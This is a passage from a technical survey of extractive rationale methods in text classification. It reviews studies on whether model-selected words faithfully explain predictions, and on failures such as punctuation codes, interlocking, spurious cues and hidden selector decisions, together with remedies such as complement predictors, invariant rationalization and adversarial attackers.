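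*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) examined four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On sentences from English film reviews, agreement between the models' highlights and human ones was mostly moderate, at 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement depended heavily on text length and task difficulty. Brandl and Eberle also found that the models' highlights contained words that mattered to the prediction, whereas gradient-based methods tended to pick out formatting and other structural elements. In the tasks of classifying sentiment and detecting signs of forced labour in news articles, they requested highlights only when the model had answered correctly, so these results don't cover its mistakes.

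*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found that highlights based on computed scores generally matched people's highlights better than those requested by a prompt, especially after fine-tuning. It notes that prompted highlights depend on how well a model follows instructions. Larger models may therefore produce better ones.

A more direct test removes the words the model named. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two Tulu-2 models to classify a text and name the most important word. In a separate session, they replaced that word with a marker for missing text and checked whether the model's answer changed. The table shows how often it did, before and after the training described below.

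| | Sentiment of tweets | Relation between two sentences | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, after | 30.0% | 45.7% | 19.9% |
| 13 billion parameters, before | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 13 billion parameters, after | 25.5% | 29.9% | 28.1% |

The low figures before training should be judged against a maximum below 100%, because many texts contain other evidence for the same answer. On 1,000 tweets, Doi and colleagues replaced every word in turn and found the one with the greatest effect on the smaller model's confidence. Replacing that word changed the answer for 34.2% of the tweets, compared with 12.4% for the words that the model itself identified. With only two labels, 34.2% is the maximum for replacing a single word, because if any replacement pushes the original label's probability below one half, the most influential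 one does. The smaller model therefore achieved a little over a third of what was possible. The larger model achieved 13.4% out of a possible 30.4%.

Doi and colleagues then trained each model on 50,000 examples of naming the most influential word, mixed with 10,000 of its original training examples. On tweets, this brought the smaller model to 30.0%, close to the maximum. They also trained models to black out the important word, or to edit the text so that the answer would change. Across all three kinds of explanation, 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task improved. Training on the correct labels instead usually brought little or no improvement.

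Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. After learning to name words for tweets, the larger model improved by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news. For news, it mostly gave names such as "Iraq" and "Google" rather than the emotional words it had learned to give for tweets, so it hadn't just memorized a list. The other two kinds of explanation transferred poorly.

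The paper reports no significant loss of classification accuracy, but after training on single-word highlights, accuracy on news fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger one. A model with better explanations is less useful if it classifies much worse. The explanations also describe the model as altered by training, not the original.

Tulu-2 is based on Llama 2, a model from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also question the test itself, because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, change its answer because of a missing comma, or keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses it is gone. They want experimenters to measure such instability separately. Doi and colleagues removed randomness from the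 models' answers, but this doesn't show how often editing an unimportant word would have changed them. Replacing random words as well would measure this.

If a model's explanation cites "tedious" but the label stays the same when that word is removed, then either the model had other evidence that the explanation left out or it never needed the word. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can count as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

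Research on free-text explanations is more encouraging, but it doesn't automatically apply to highlights. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models, including proprietary ones, on two-label tasks. A model's explanations helped a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions, and they helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that the explanations draw partly on something specific to the model. However, an explanation can help with such predictions by stating a general rule, such as that age was decisive, without identifying which words in the text mattered.

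In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models' explanations more faithful. They inserted a word or phrase into a question, such as "secretly" into a story about someone staying late at the office. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its free-text explanation if the insertion had changed its answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on questions from other datasets. Training on random insertions carried over only weakly, and in only one of two models, to phrases expressing the user's opinion. After ordinary supervised training, the models could predict, when asked, which insertions would change their answers, but they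 still struggled to mention those insertions in their explanations.

### Access, cost and guarantees

| Method | Access needed | Computing cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and select words | Network internals for attention and gradients, output probabilities for deletion | From one pass per text to thousands | None, and different scores can disagree |
| Optimize a mask | Gradients through the whole network | Hundreds of passes and gradient computations per text | None, though the search tests both the kept and the removed words |
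| FRESH | Labelled training texts and freedom to replace the classifier | Training at least two models, then scoring and classifying each text | The new predictor received only the extracted words |
| Ask a language model | Prompts only | A short extra answer per text | None |

The right choice depends largely on whether the developer can replace the classifier. If she can, FRESH takes little compute to run and gives the only firm guarantee, but it loses some accuracy on most tasks. If she has to explain a classifier already in use, deletion scores are a reasonable start, and testing whole candidate rationales catches words that affect the prediction jointly. Mask optimization is worth the computation mainly when readers need connected phrases and there are few texts to explain.

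Training a language model to produce faithful highlights takes a lot of computation up front. For the smaller Tulu-2 model, finding the influential words took about 21 GPU-hours on a high-end card, and training took another eight. A developer who can only send prompts can't do this, but she can test the highlights she receives. For each text, she can replace the highlighted words in one copy and the same number of random words in another, then run both copies several times. If the answer changes no more often for the first copy than for the second, she has no evidence that the highlighted words mattered.

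## How selection credits the wrong words

Training a selector and a predictor together guarantees that the prediction comes from the kept words, but those words may not be evidence for the label. The selector can learn to keep punctuation, the wrong sentence, or praise for the wrong quality, and the classifier's accuracy often doesn't reveal the error.

### A code made of punctuation

Suppose the selector reads each beer review, predicts its label, and keeps only a full stop if the label is positive or only a comma if it is negative.

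| Review | Label | Kept | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovely colour, thick head. | positive | . | positive |
| Muddy colour, no head. | negative | , | negative |

The predictor only has to learn that a full stop means "positive" and a comma means "negative". If the selector judges every review correctly, the predictor is always right. But both reviews contain a comma and a full stop, so the presence of either mark doesn't indicate whether the reviewer liked the beer. The predictor gets that information entirely from which mark the selector keeps.

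The training objective does not distinguish this code from a good rationale. With two equally common labels, the kept mark carries 1 bit of information about the label, which is the maximum. The code's penalty is also small. With the penalty settings used earlier for the 2016 system, keeping one isolated word in the middle of a review adds 0.0015 to the objective, half as much as keeping the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

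*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the 2019 paper by Yu, Chang and colleagues, calls this failure degeneration. In principle, it can occur in any system of this design whose selector is good enough to guess the label. That may partly explain why BERT selectors predicted the labels of beer reviews better than GRUs but chose worse evidence, though no experiment has isolated this cause.

To look for the failure in the 2016 system, Yu, Chang and colleagues trained it on passages that discuss only a beer's appearance and penalized long or fragmented rationales. The system tended to keep colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". They infer that the selector had assigned some colours to the positive label and others to the negative one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full passages. The example is less clear-cut than selecting a full stop would be,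 because colour can be real evidence about appearance, as in the criticism "washed out yellow".

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Its selector first classifies the full text and then chooses words with the predicted label as an extra input, which makes a code for the label easier to learn. From a review that described a beer as "pretty gross" and "like swamp water", this selector kept ". looks", "no" and "no".

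Their remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the discarded words. A code leaves all the real evidence behind, so the complement predictor does well. The selector then pays a penalty of

$$\max(0,\; L_p - L_c + h)$$

where $L_p$ is the predictor's loss on the kept words, $L_c$ is the complement predictor's loss on the rest, and $h$ is the gap that the developer wants between them. For example, let $h$ be 0.5. With the punctuation code, both losses might be 0.05, and the penalty is 0.5. If the selector instead keeps all the real evidence, the complement predictor can only guess. Its loss rises to 0.69 and the penalty disappears.

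The table shows results on full beer reviews with labels for appearance. Precision and recall measure agreement with human annotations.

| Selector | Accuracy, 10% kept | Precision, 10% kept | Recall, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.1% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| 2016 design with complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.1% | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| Predicts the label first, with complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% | 79.4% |

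Adding the complement predictor restored almost all the precision that the label-first selector had lost, but lowered accuracy by about one point. In the 2016 design, it mainly improved recall.

The rationale still left out much of the evidence. On the passages about appearance alone, the complement predictor identified the label 73.6% of the time from the words the label-first selector discarded. This was down from 85.8% without the penalty but well above chance. Two people also tried to guess the sentiment from the discarded words. They said they had too little information for 54% of the texts, compared with 43.5% when the 2016 design chose the rationale.

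Codes are probably less of a problem when the system predicts a rating. When Yu, Chang and colleagues ran the 2016 design on the original ratings, precision was 90.1% when it kept 10% of the words, about four points higher than with two labels. They think the finer feedback from ratings makes a code less likely to emerge.

### A predictor that can't learn the code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the objective favours codes under fairly general conditions. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a length penalty keeps at most one feature. A 145-word review with two possible labels easily meets the second condition. When the label is uncertain, the selector can use different masks to convey different probabilities, and 145 words allow an enormous number of masks.

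In one experiment on pictures of handwritten digits, an existing joint method called L2X kept a single pixel from each picture, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. The predictor could infer from the pixel's position which digit the selector had recognized.

Jethani and colleagues test for the code with a checking model trained on pictures in which each pixel is hidden with probability ½. These masks don't depend on the picture, so the model can't learn the code from them, whereas a new classifier trained on the extracts could. Given the one pixel L2X selected from each picture, the checking model identified 11.4% of the digits, about as many as guessing among ten would.

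Their own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks in the same way. This predictor doesn't learn a code, so the selector can lower its loss only by choosing features the predictor finds informative without one. REAL-X identified 93.8% of the digits with its own predictor and 86.7% with the checking model. Two other joint methods scored about 93% with their own predictors but only 50.3% and 56.9% with the checking model.

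This comparison favours REAL-X because its predictor and the checking model learn from the same kind of masks. In a more independent test, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected parts of 50 chest X-rays were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

Jethani and colleagues didn't test on text, where training with masks that keep half the words may prepare the predictor poorly for short extracts. Such a mask leaves about 72 words of a 145-word review and almost never as few as 15, so the predictor would be trained on practically no 10% extracts. An experimenter could lower the probability of keeping each word, but then the predictor would rarely receive a complete phrase.

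The random masks also address a subtler omission, in which the selector uses a word to decide which others to keep but leaves that word out of the rationale. For example, whether "terrifying" is praise depends on whether the film is a horror film or a cartoon for small children. A selector can use the genre to choose other words without including the genre itself. In the paper's medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative, and the selector can show the right scan without the blood test. On artificial data with a known feature of this kind, REAL-X always selected it, while the other methods did so in 24% to 62% of cases.

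### Locked into an early choice

A selector can also go wrong without any code, because the predictor learns only from what the selector gives it. Yu and colleagues (2021) call this problem interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. They illustrate it with a two-sentence text from which the selector may keep one sentence. Sentence A is the better evidence. The table gives the loss for each combination of selector and predictor.

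| | Predictor fitted to A | Predictor fitted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps B | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the selector starts with B and the predictor adapts to it, for a loss of 2. If the selector switches to A, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has never learned to use A. If the predictor adapts to A while the selector keeps B, the loss rises to 20. The loss falls to 1 only if both change at once, but training adjusts both networks in small steps.

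The same numbers show what happens when the selector chooses at random. If it keeps A with probability $\pi$, the expected losses for the two predictors are

$$\text{fitted to A: } \pi + 20(1-\pi) = 20 - 19\pi, \qquad \text{fitted to B: } 10\pi + 2(1-\pi) = 2 + 8\pi$$

At $\pi = 0.5$, the predictor fitted to B has a loss of 6, against 10.5 for the one fitted to A. With the predictor fitted to B, every increase in $\pi$ raises the loss, so training pushes the selector towards B. If the predictor always adapts fully, the loss rises from 2 at $\pi = 0$ to about 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$, then falls to 1 at $\pi = 1$. The selector will learn to keep A only if it starts by keeping A more than two thirds of the time.

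Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the selection probabilities. Training the predictor picks the lowest of these lines at each point. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave, so it can bulge upwards but never sag. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice.

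Concavity allows traps but doesn't guarantee them. If one predictor could reach a loss of 1 on A and 2 on B, the expected loss would be $2 - \pi$, which falls steadily as the selector shifts towards A. The trap exists because the predictor does badly on sentences it has rarely received. This is a realistic worry early in training, when the 2016 selector picked mostly irrelevant words.

Attention instead gives the predictor a weighted mixture of both sentences, so the predictor learns something about each. Under certain assumptions, the loss is convex in the attention weights, so training can't get stuck with all the weight on the worse sentence. But the mixture with the lowest loss usually includes both sentences, and it may even give more weight to the worse one.

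The paper's remedy, A2R, combines attention over the whole text with selection of only part of it. The selector produces one set of attention weights for two predictors. The attention predictor reads the whole text with those weights, and the other predictor receives only the sentences or words with the highest weights. The selector learns from the attention predictor's loss, plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. After training, the developer discards the attention predictor, so the final prediction uses only the selected text.

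Yu and colleagues tested this by deliberately setting up training to favour the wrong words. In beer reviews, the first sentence is usually about appearance, so it is the wrong evidence for aroma or palate. In one test, they trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10 to 20 rounds before joint training began. In another, they added a comma or full stop to the first sentence, and the choice of mark matched the label in 70% to 80% of reviews. The table gives some of the results.

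| Test | System | Accuracy | First sentence selected | F1 with human annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palate, 10 rounds | 2016 design | 77.3% | 63.9% | 5.5 |
| Palate, 10 rounds | A2R | 82.8% | 27.5% | 45.5 |
| Palate, 20 rounds | 2016 design | 75.6% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Palate, 20 rounds | A2R | 76.7% | 97.0% | 0.6 |
| Aroma, punctuation matching 80% | 2016 design | 83.3% | 99.9% | 3.4 |
| Aroma, punctuation matching 80% | A2R | 85.8% | 29.8% | 53.2 |

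In the punctuation test, the 2016 design selected the wrong sentence in almost every review, but its accuracy was only 2.5 points below A2R's, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the problem.

A2R failed on palate after 20 rounds. A version guided only by attention also failed, although in theory it shouldn't suffer from interlocking. Yu and colleagues suspect the predictor had become so confident on first sentences that it no longer produced useful gradients.

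With ordinary training, the gains are smaller. F1 rose from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma, but only from 72.8 to 72.9 for appearance. During the first six or seven rounds, the 2016 design often selected sentences about the wrong aspect when trained on aroma or palate. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of interlocking, but the ratings for different aspects are correlated, so a selector could make the same mistake without interlocking.

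*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) argues that A2R can't guarantee an escape from interlocking and that it adds a setting to tune, the strength of the disagreement penalty. Values from 0.1 to 2 all worked reasonably well in the original A2R experiments, so tuning may be the lesser problem.

Another solution is to train the two networks separately. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, do this and look for a good selector with a genetic search, which keeps a population of candidates and varies the most successful ones. They argue that earlier remedies only reduce interlocking, and report better results than several competing systems on one artificial and one real dataset. The FRESH pipeline of Jain and colleagues also avoids the loop, because its first classifier learns from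 full texts.

### Praise for the wrong quality

Even with perfect training, a selector can pick the wrong words if those words correlate with the label in the data. In the full set of beer reviews, Lei and colleagues found that the ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, rising to 79.1% between taste and overall impression. People who enjoy a beer's taste tend to rate its appearance highly too, so "delicious" predicts a good appearance score. If the selector keeps "delicious", the rationale correctly shows what the predictor used, but the word is a spurious cue for appearance.

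The 2016 experiments avoided most of this by training on reviews whose ratings were less correlated. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) look for a method that can learn from the correlated reviews. They start with a simple model of a review with a sentence about smell, a sentence about palate and an overall verdict, each either favourable or unfavourable. The smell sentence reflects what determines the smell rating, the verdict is partly a result of that rating, and the palate sentence tends to agree with the other two. They choose the probabilities so that each sentence matches the smell rating 90% of the time. All three then have the same mutual information with that rating, so the usual objective does not favour the smell sentence.

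Separating them requires more information, which Chang and colleagues get by dividing the data into groups called environments, such as different brands of beer. In the example, half the smell sentences are favourable for the first brand and 60% for the second. The table shows how often the smell rating is high when the kept sentence is favourable.

| Kept sentence | First brand | Second brand |
|---|---|---|
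| Smell | 90% | 90% |
| Overall verdict | 90% | 92.6% |
| Palate | 90% | 91.2% |

Only the smell sentence has the same relationship to the rating for both brands. The method therefore looks for a rationale $R$ such that knowing the environment $E$ doesn't help to predict the label:

$$H(Y \mid R, E) = H(Y \mid R)$$

In practice, the selector works with two predictors. Both receive the rationale, but only one also receives the environment. With $L_i$ for the loss of the predictor without the environment and $L_e$ for the loss of the one with it, the selector minimizes

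$$L_i + \lambda \max(0,\; L_i - L_e)$$

If the selector keeps the overall verdict, the predictor that knows the brand has a slight advantage, and the selector pays for it.

The advantage can be very small. In this example, with equal numbers of reviews from the two brands, knowing the brand removes less than 0.002 of the about 0.47 bits of uncertainty that remain when the verdict is kept. That difference is enough for a proof, but a neural network trained on a few thousand reviews would probably never detect it, so environments have to differ much more to be useful.

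The method also assumes that the real evidence has the same relationship to the label in every environment and that the spurious cues don't. If reviewers on two websites dislike Jim Carrey equally, dividing the reviews by website won't expose his name as a spurious cue. If the reviewers on one site give higher ratings for the same praise, the method will penalize words of praise, because their relationship to the label changes. Someone therefore has to know the data well enough to choose suitable environments. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the method to toxic language detection and makes the same assumption.

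Chang and colleagues first tested the invariant method on film reviews with added punctuation. They split 25,000 training reviews at random into two environments and added a comma or a full stop to each review. The added mark matched the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test reviews. The 2016 objective selected the added mark in 78.2% of test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy, while the invariant method never selected it and reached 87.1%. The test was close to an ideal case for the invariant method, because the two environments differed only in how reliably the added mark matched the label.

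The complement predictor would make this problem worse. Since the punctuation helps to predict the label, a selector that must leave nothing useful behind has to include it. Chang and colleagues therefore left the system with this predictor out of the punctuation test, but they included it in a test on beer reviews. They grouped the reviews into environments by how well the other ratings predicted the target rating, and trained only on the more correlated half. The table shows F1 scores for agreement with human annotations when each system kept 20 words.

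| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 objective | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| With complement predictor | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| Invariant | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

For appearance, only 13.5% of the words selected under the 2016 objective were in the right sentences, fewer than we would expect from random selection. The invariant method reached 58.0%. The system with the complement predictor was slightly more accurate on validation data than the invariant method (82.6% versus 81.3%), but its rationales for appearance were hardly better than those of the 2016 objective.

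The beer experiment needed the ratings for the other aspects to form the environments, and Lei and colleagues needed the same ratings to find less correlated reviews. All three methods also used a validation set drawn from the less correlated half. A developer without such data might choose a worse version of the model.

### Correlations that selection creates

The punctuation code could arise even if every spurious cue were removed from the data, because neither the comma nor the full stop correlates with the label until the selector starts choosing between them. Liu and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) that this is a distinct kind of spurious correlation, one that the selector adds to clean data.

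The correlation can start small. Suppose every review contains a full stop and a comma, and an untrained selector happens to keep the full stop in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and the comma in the rest. If the two labels are equally common, 60% of the reviews that reach the predictor as a full stop are positive, so the predictor learns to lean towards "positive" when it receives one. Keeping full stops in positive reviews now lowers the loss, so the selector does it more often and the correlation grows. Interlocking then keeps the selector and predictor using this code.

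To show that a predictor can learn from meaningless selections, Liu and colleagues trained a selector solely to keep 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accurate predictions. They then trained a predictor on these fragments, using the reviews' aroma labels. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while a predictor trained on full texts scored about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to treat trivial patterns as evidence.

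The two figures support a weaker conclusion, that a predictor can reach a low training loss on nearly useless fragments. The selector learns from that loss. The first predictor did much worse on validation data, which suggests that it had largely memorized its training fragments. If the selector had created a correlation, it should also appear in new reviews. The 58% probably understates how much sentiment the fragments contained, because a predictor trained on full texts has no experience with scattered words. In the 2019 experiments on appearance, a classifier trained on random 10% selections reached 65.7% on held-out reviews.

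The remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that searches each text for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick the full stop from a negative review. With $Z_A$ for the attacker's words, $f$ for the predictor and CE for the cross-entropy, the two additional losses for a task with two labels are

$$\text{attacker: } \mathrm{CE}\big(1 - Y,\, f(Z_A)\big), \qquad \text{predictor: } \mathrm{CE}\big([\tfrac12, \tfrac12],\, f(Z_A)\big)$$

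The second loss trains the predictor to give both labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's words. Once a full stop no longer changes the prediction, the selector gains nothing by keeping it.

The attacker can also pick real evidence. A negative review may contain some praise, and if the attacker picks it, the predictor would learn to treat that praise as uninformative. Liu and colleagues answer that praise appears at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, the predictor receives a phrase such as "lovely colour" equally often from the selector, with a target of 1 for "positive", and from the attacker, with a target of 0.5. The best prediction is the average, 0.75, which still gives the right label, but the predictor's confidence may be well below what the evidence justifies.

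On beer reviews, adding the attacker to the 2016 objective raised F1 in all nine combinations of aspect and rationale length, by between 0.9 points for palate and 9.0 for appearance. Adding it to a system whose selector and predictor share part of one network also raised F1 in all nine, by 1.8 to 6.9 points. On hotel reviews, adding it to the 2016 objective raised F1 for service from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. With the shared network, the gains on hotel reviews were only 0.2 to 2.9 points.

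Liu and colleagues argue that improvements across so many settings are unlikely to be luck, even with a single random seed. This is a reasonable argument about the direction of the effect, but not about the size of each gain, and a gain of 0.2 points could easily be noise. They report that the attacker often succeeded against an ordinary predictor, but only about half the time against one trained with the extra loss. This confirms that the training worked as intended, but the predictor may have weaknesses that this attacker doesn't find.

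The theory behind the attacker covers only patterns unrelated to the label in the original data, so it does not cover "delicious" as a cue for appearance. The attacker can find the word in a review of a tasty but ugly beer, and the predictor will become less confident in that cue. But "delicious" is more common in reviews that praise the beer's looks, so the argument that real evidence survives the attack applies to this cue too. A developer with correlated ratings would still need environments or less correlated training data.

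Another option is to change what the selector is rewarded for. *Breaking Free from MMI* uses a vector-length objective, which gives the selector no direct reward for signalling the label through a code. Combining this objective with the usual one restores the incentive to do so.

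## What extracted rationales tell a reader about a model

A selector that keeps the wrong words also misleads anyone who reads them as an explanation. Lei and colleagues offered rationales as "interpretable justifications" for neural networks, which had become more accurate but harder to understand. A rationale is short, so a busy reader will look at it. It uses the text's own words, so it can't introduce an invented fact, as a free-text explanation can. The reader can also check the surrounding text in the source. If a selector chose the rationale, the predictor never received the other words.

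*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes three uses for a rationale. Someone affected by a decision could dispute it, either because the model ignored an important passage or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the right one. A developer could use the same distinction to decide what to repair. Someone who doesn't know the right answer could trust the model less if its rationale consists of punctuation. All three uses assume that the rationale describes how the model reached its label.

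### What the exclusion guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues call the main advantage of selecting before predicting "certification of exclusion", meaning that the words left out contribute nothing to the prediction. For the same reason, DeYoung and colleagues regard such rationales as inherently faithful. Writing $m$ for the selector and $f$ for the predictor, the system's label for a text $x$ is

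$$\hat y = f\big(m(x) \odot x\big)$$

where $\odot$ blanks out every word with a mask value of 0. The text appears twice in this formula. The predictor receives only the kept words, but the selector computes the mask from all of them. Changing a discarded word can't change the label as long as the mask stays the same. But it can change the mask, and the label may change as a result.

Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review to show how this could mislead a reader: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" predicts a negative label more reliably than "disappointed", because people also write "not disappointed". The selector has learned to imitate human rationales, and people rarely give a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. It therefore chooses a negative label because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the classifier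 as the rationale.

Because the selector passes on "disappointed" only when it has already classified the text as negative, the predictor learns to treat the word as a reliable sign of a negative label. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, although neither word would appear in the rationale. To a reader, the system seems to give too much weight to one mildly critical word. Jacovi and Goldberg call this failure a dominant selector. Unlike a punctuation code, the selected word is real evidence for the label, so nothing in the rationale looks odd.

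Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe how to build a model with a hidden decision:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Make a selector that keeps the first word of a text if this classifier predicts a positive label, and the first two words if it predicts a negative one.
3. Train a predictor to recover the classifier's label from the kept words.

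The finished system should be as accurate as the ordinary classifier, but its rationales do not explain its predictions. Penalizing evidence left in the discarded text doesn't help, because the selector can keep all the evidence and add the one-word or two-word signal. The longer rationale would even look more reasonable. In a less obvious version, the selector keeps the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the hidden classifier's prediction. A single network could then learn to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together, and it would look like any other selector.

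Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a rationale without knowing why the selector chose it is no better than accepting a prediction without an explanation. They compare rationales to the last internal vector of an image classifier. The prediction depends entirely on that vector, and similar images have similar vectors, but nobody considers the vector an explanation, because the network that computes it is opaque.

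This comparison is fair to the selector, but it omits that a rationale can help a reader check a label without explaining the model. A reader who sees only "disappointed" can find the word in the review and see that the complaint is about the film's length. She then has good reason to doubt the label, even though she knows nothing about the role of "Iran".

The guarantee also doesn't cover how the predictor combines the words it receives. If the rationale is "not the most gripping", a reader can't tell whether the predictor treated the phrase as a criticism or just reacted to "not".

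### Signs of a hidden decision

To test whether real systems pass on information in unexpected ways, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess each system's prediction using only the mask, a list of ones and zeros that contains none of the words. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

| | Chance | 2016 design | Masks with exact zeros (Bastings and colleagues, 2019) | FRESH |
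|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Clinical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

The masks clearly carry some information about the label, but this could happen even if the selector only picks out evidence and doesn't use the mask to encode the label. If unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end, for example, such a selector will keep later words in negative reviews. A mask also shows how long the text is, and length may differ between news topics.

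In a second experiment, which has a better baseline, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to guess the prediction from counts of things such as commas, dashes and capital letters in the rationales. For news topics, they guessed correctly for 43% to 48% of the rationales, compared with 41% from the same counts in the full texts. On IMDb reviews, the figures were 58% for the 2016 design and 52% for FRESH, compared with 51% for full texts. Selection therefore makes the prediction slightly easier to guess from these counts. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that this doesn't prove the predictors use such patterns, but they argue that nothing in the design prevents it.

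### Replies from the defenders

One reply is to make a weaker claim about rationales. Liu and colleagues write that selection is meant to explain the connection between texts and labels, not the output of a specific model. On this view, "disappointed" is a good rationale if reviews containing it tend to be negative, regardless of why the selector chose it. Rationales of this kind are useful to a researcher who wants to know what reviewers complain about, but not to a defendant who wants to know why a model predicted that he would reoffend.

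Liu and colleagues also accept Zheng and colleagues' argument that earlier remedies can't rule out degenerate selection. Their own remedy, the attacker network, should work against a code made of full stops. It probably wouldn't stop the selector in the example about Iran, because "disappointed" is connected with the label in the original data and would keep much of its influence on the predictor.

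Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, in a scheme called predict-select-verify. The predictor first labels the full text, and a selector then looks for a subset of the words that gets the same label from the same predictor. The selector can't influence the label, because it has already been chosen. Accuracy doesn't drop either. On film reviews, by contrast, the 2016 design with BERT made 160% more errors than a full-text classifier, and FRESH made 20% more. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can explain their decisions without making worse ones.

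The guarantee is now that the words in the rationale are enough to get the label, though other words may have contributed to it. Zheng and colleagues object that the check requires running the predictor on a text with words missing, where its outputs may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by including randomly masked texts in the predictor's training.

The check is also easy to pass. In another example, a long review of a book holder praises the holder's strength but complains about its price and clamps. The word "nice" alone would be enough for a positive label, but it tells the reader almost nothing about how the model weighed the praise against the complaints. A rationale that includes both would be longer but more useful, so the shortest sufficient rationale isn't necessarily the best for a reader.

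To get more informative rationales, Jacovi and Goldberg have the user ask why the model chose label $c$ instead of another label, $\hat c$. The user highlights words $h$ that she thinks support $\hat c$. If the predictor doesn't give $\hat c$ for those words alone, she learns that it disagrees with her about them. If it does, a program searches for the smallest addition that restores the original label:

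$$h_c = \arg\min_{h' \supset h,\; f(h' \odot x) = c} |h'|$$

In one example, a classifier wrongly labelled a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. It labelled the story correctly when the headline was removed, but adding back any one of the words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the error. A developer can act on this because it shows which words outweighed the evidence in the body of the article. But Jacovi and Goldberg picked the handful of published errors to illustrate the method, and they didn't test whether it helps users.

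### Rationales that change with a synonym

If readers could learn how a selector behaves, they could allow for its tendencies. Zheng and colleagues tested this on single sentences from film reviews, using the 2016 design and the masks with exact zeros. They replaced one noun, verb or adjective in each sentence with a synonym that BERT scored as natural in that position. For example, "piece" became "slice" in "a pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking". People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the original rationale was still adequate in all 91.

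Even when the predicted label stayed the same, the rationale changed in 23% of cases for the 2016 design and 34% for the masks with exact zeros. The replaced word itself accounted for 78% of the changes with the 2016 design but only 30% with the other masks, where changes often occurred five or more words away. Nouns and verbs changed more often than adjectives and adverbs, which makes sense because adjectives and adverbs carry most of the sentiment.

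These figures somewhat overstate the problem for the masks with exact zeros. Those masks can also take values between 0 and 1, and Zheng and colleagues counted a word as selected if its value was nonzero. A shift from 0 to 0.01 would therefore count as a change, although it would barely affect the predictor. For both systems, most changes involved a single word.

Zheng and colleagues then showed ten examples of a model's choices to graduate students who knew machine learning. For 20 further pairs of sentences, the students had to match two rationales to the original and altered versions. They got 45 of their 80 answers right. Guessing would get about 40 right on average, and would do at least as well as the students about one time in six. The students had evidently not learned to predict the selector's smallest choices. The test was very hard, though, and a reader who can't predict whether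 a selector will keep "piece" or drop "slice" may still learn something from seeing it keep "pleasurably".

### What ERASER measures

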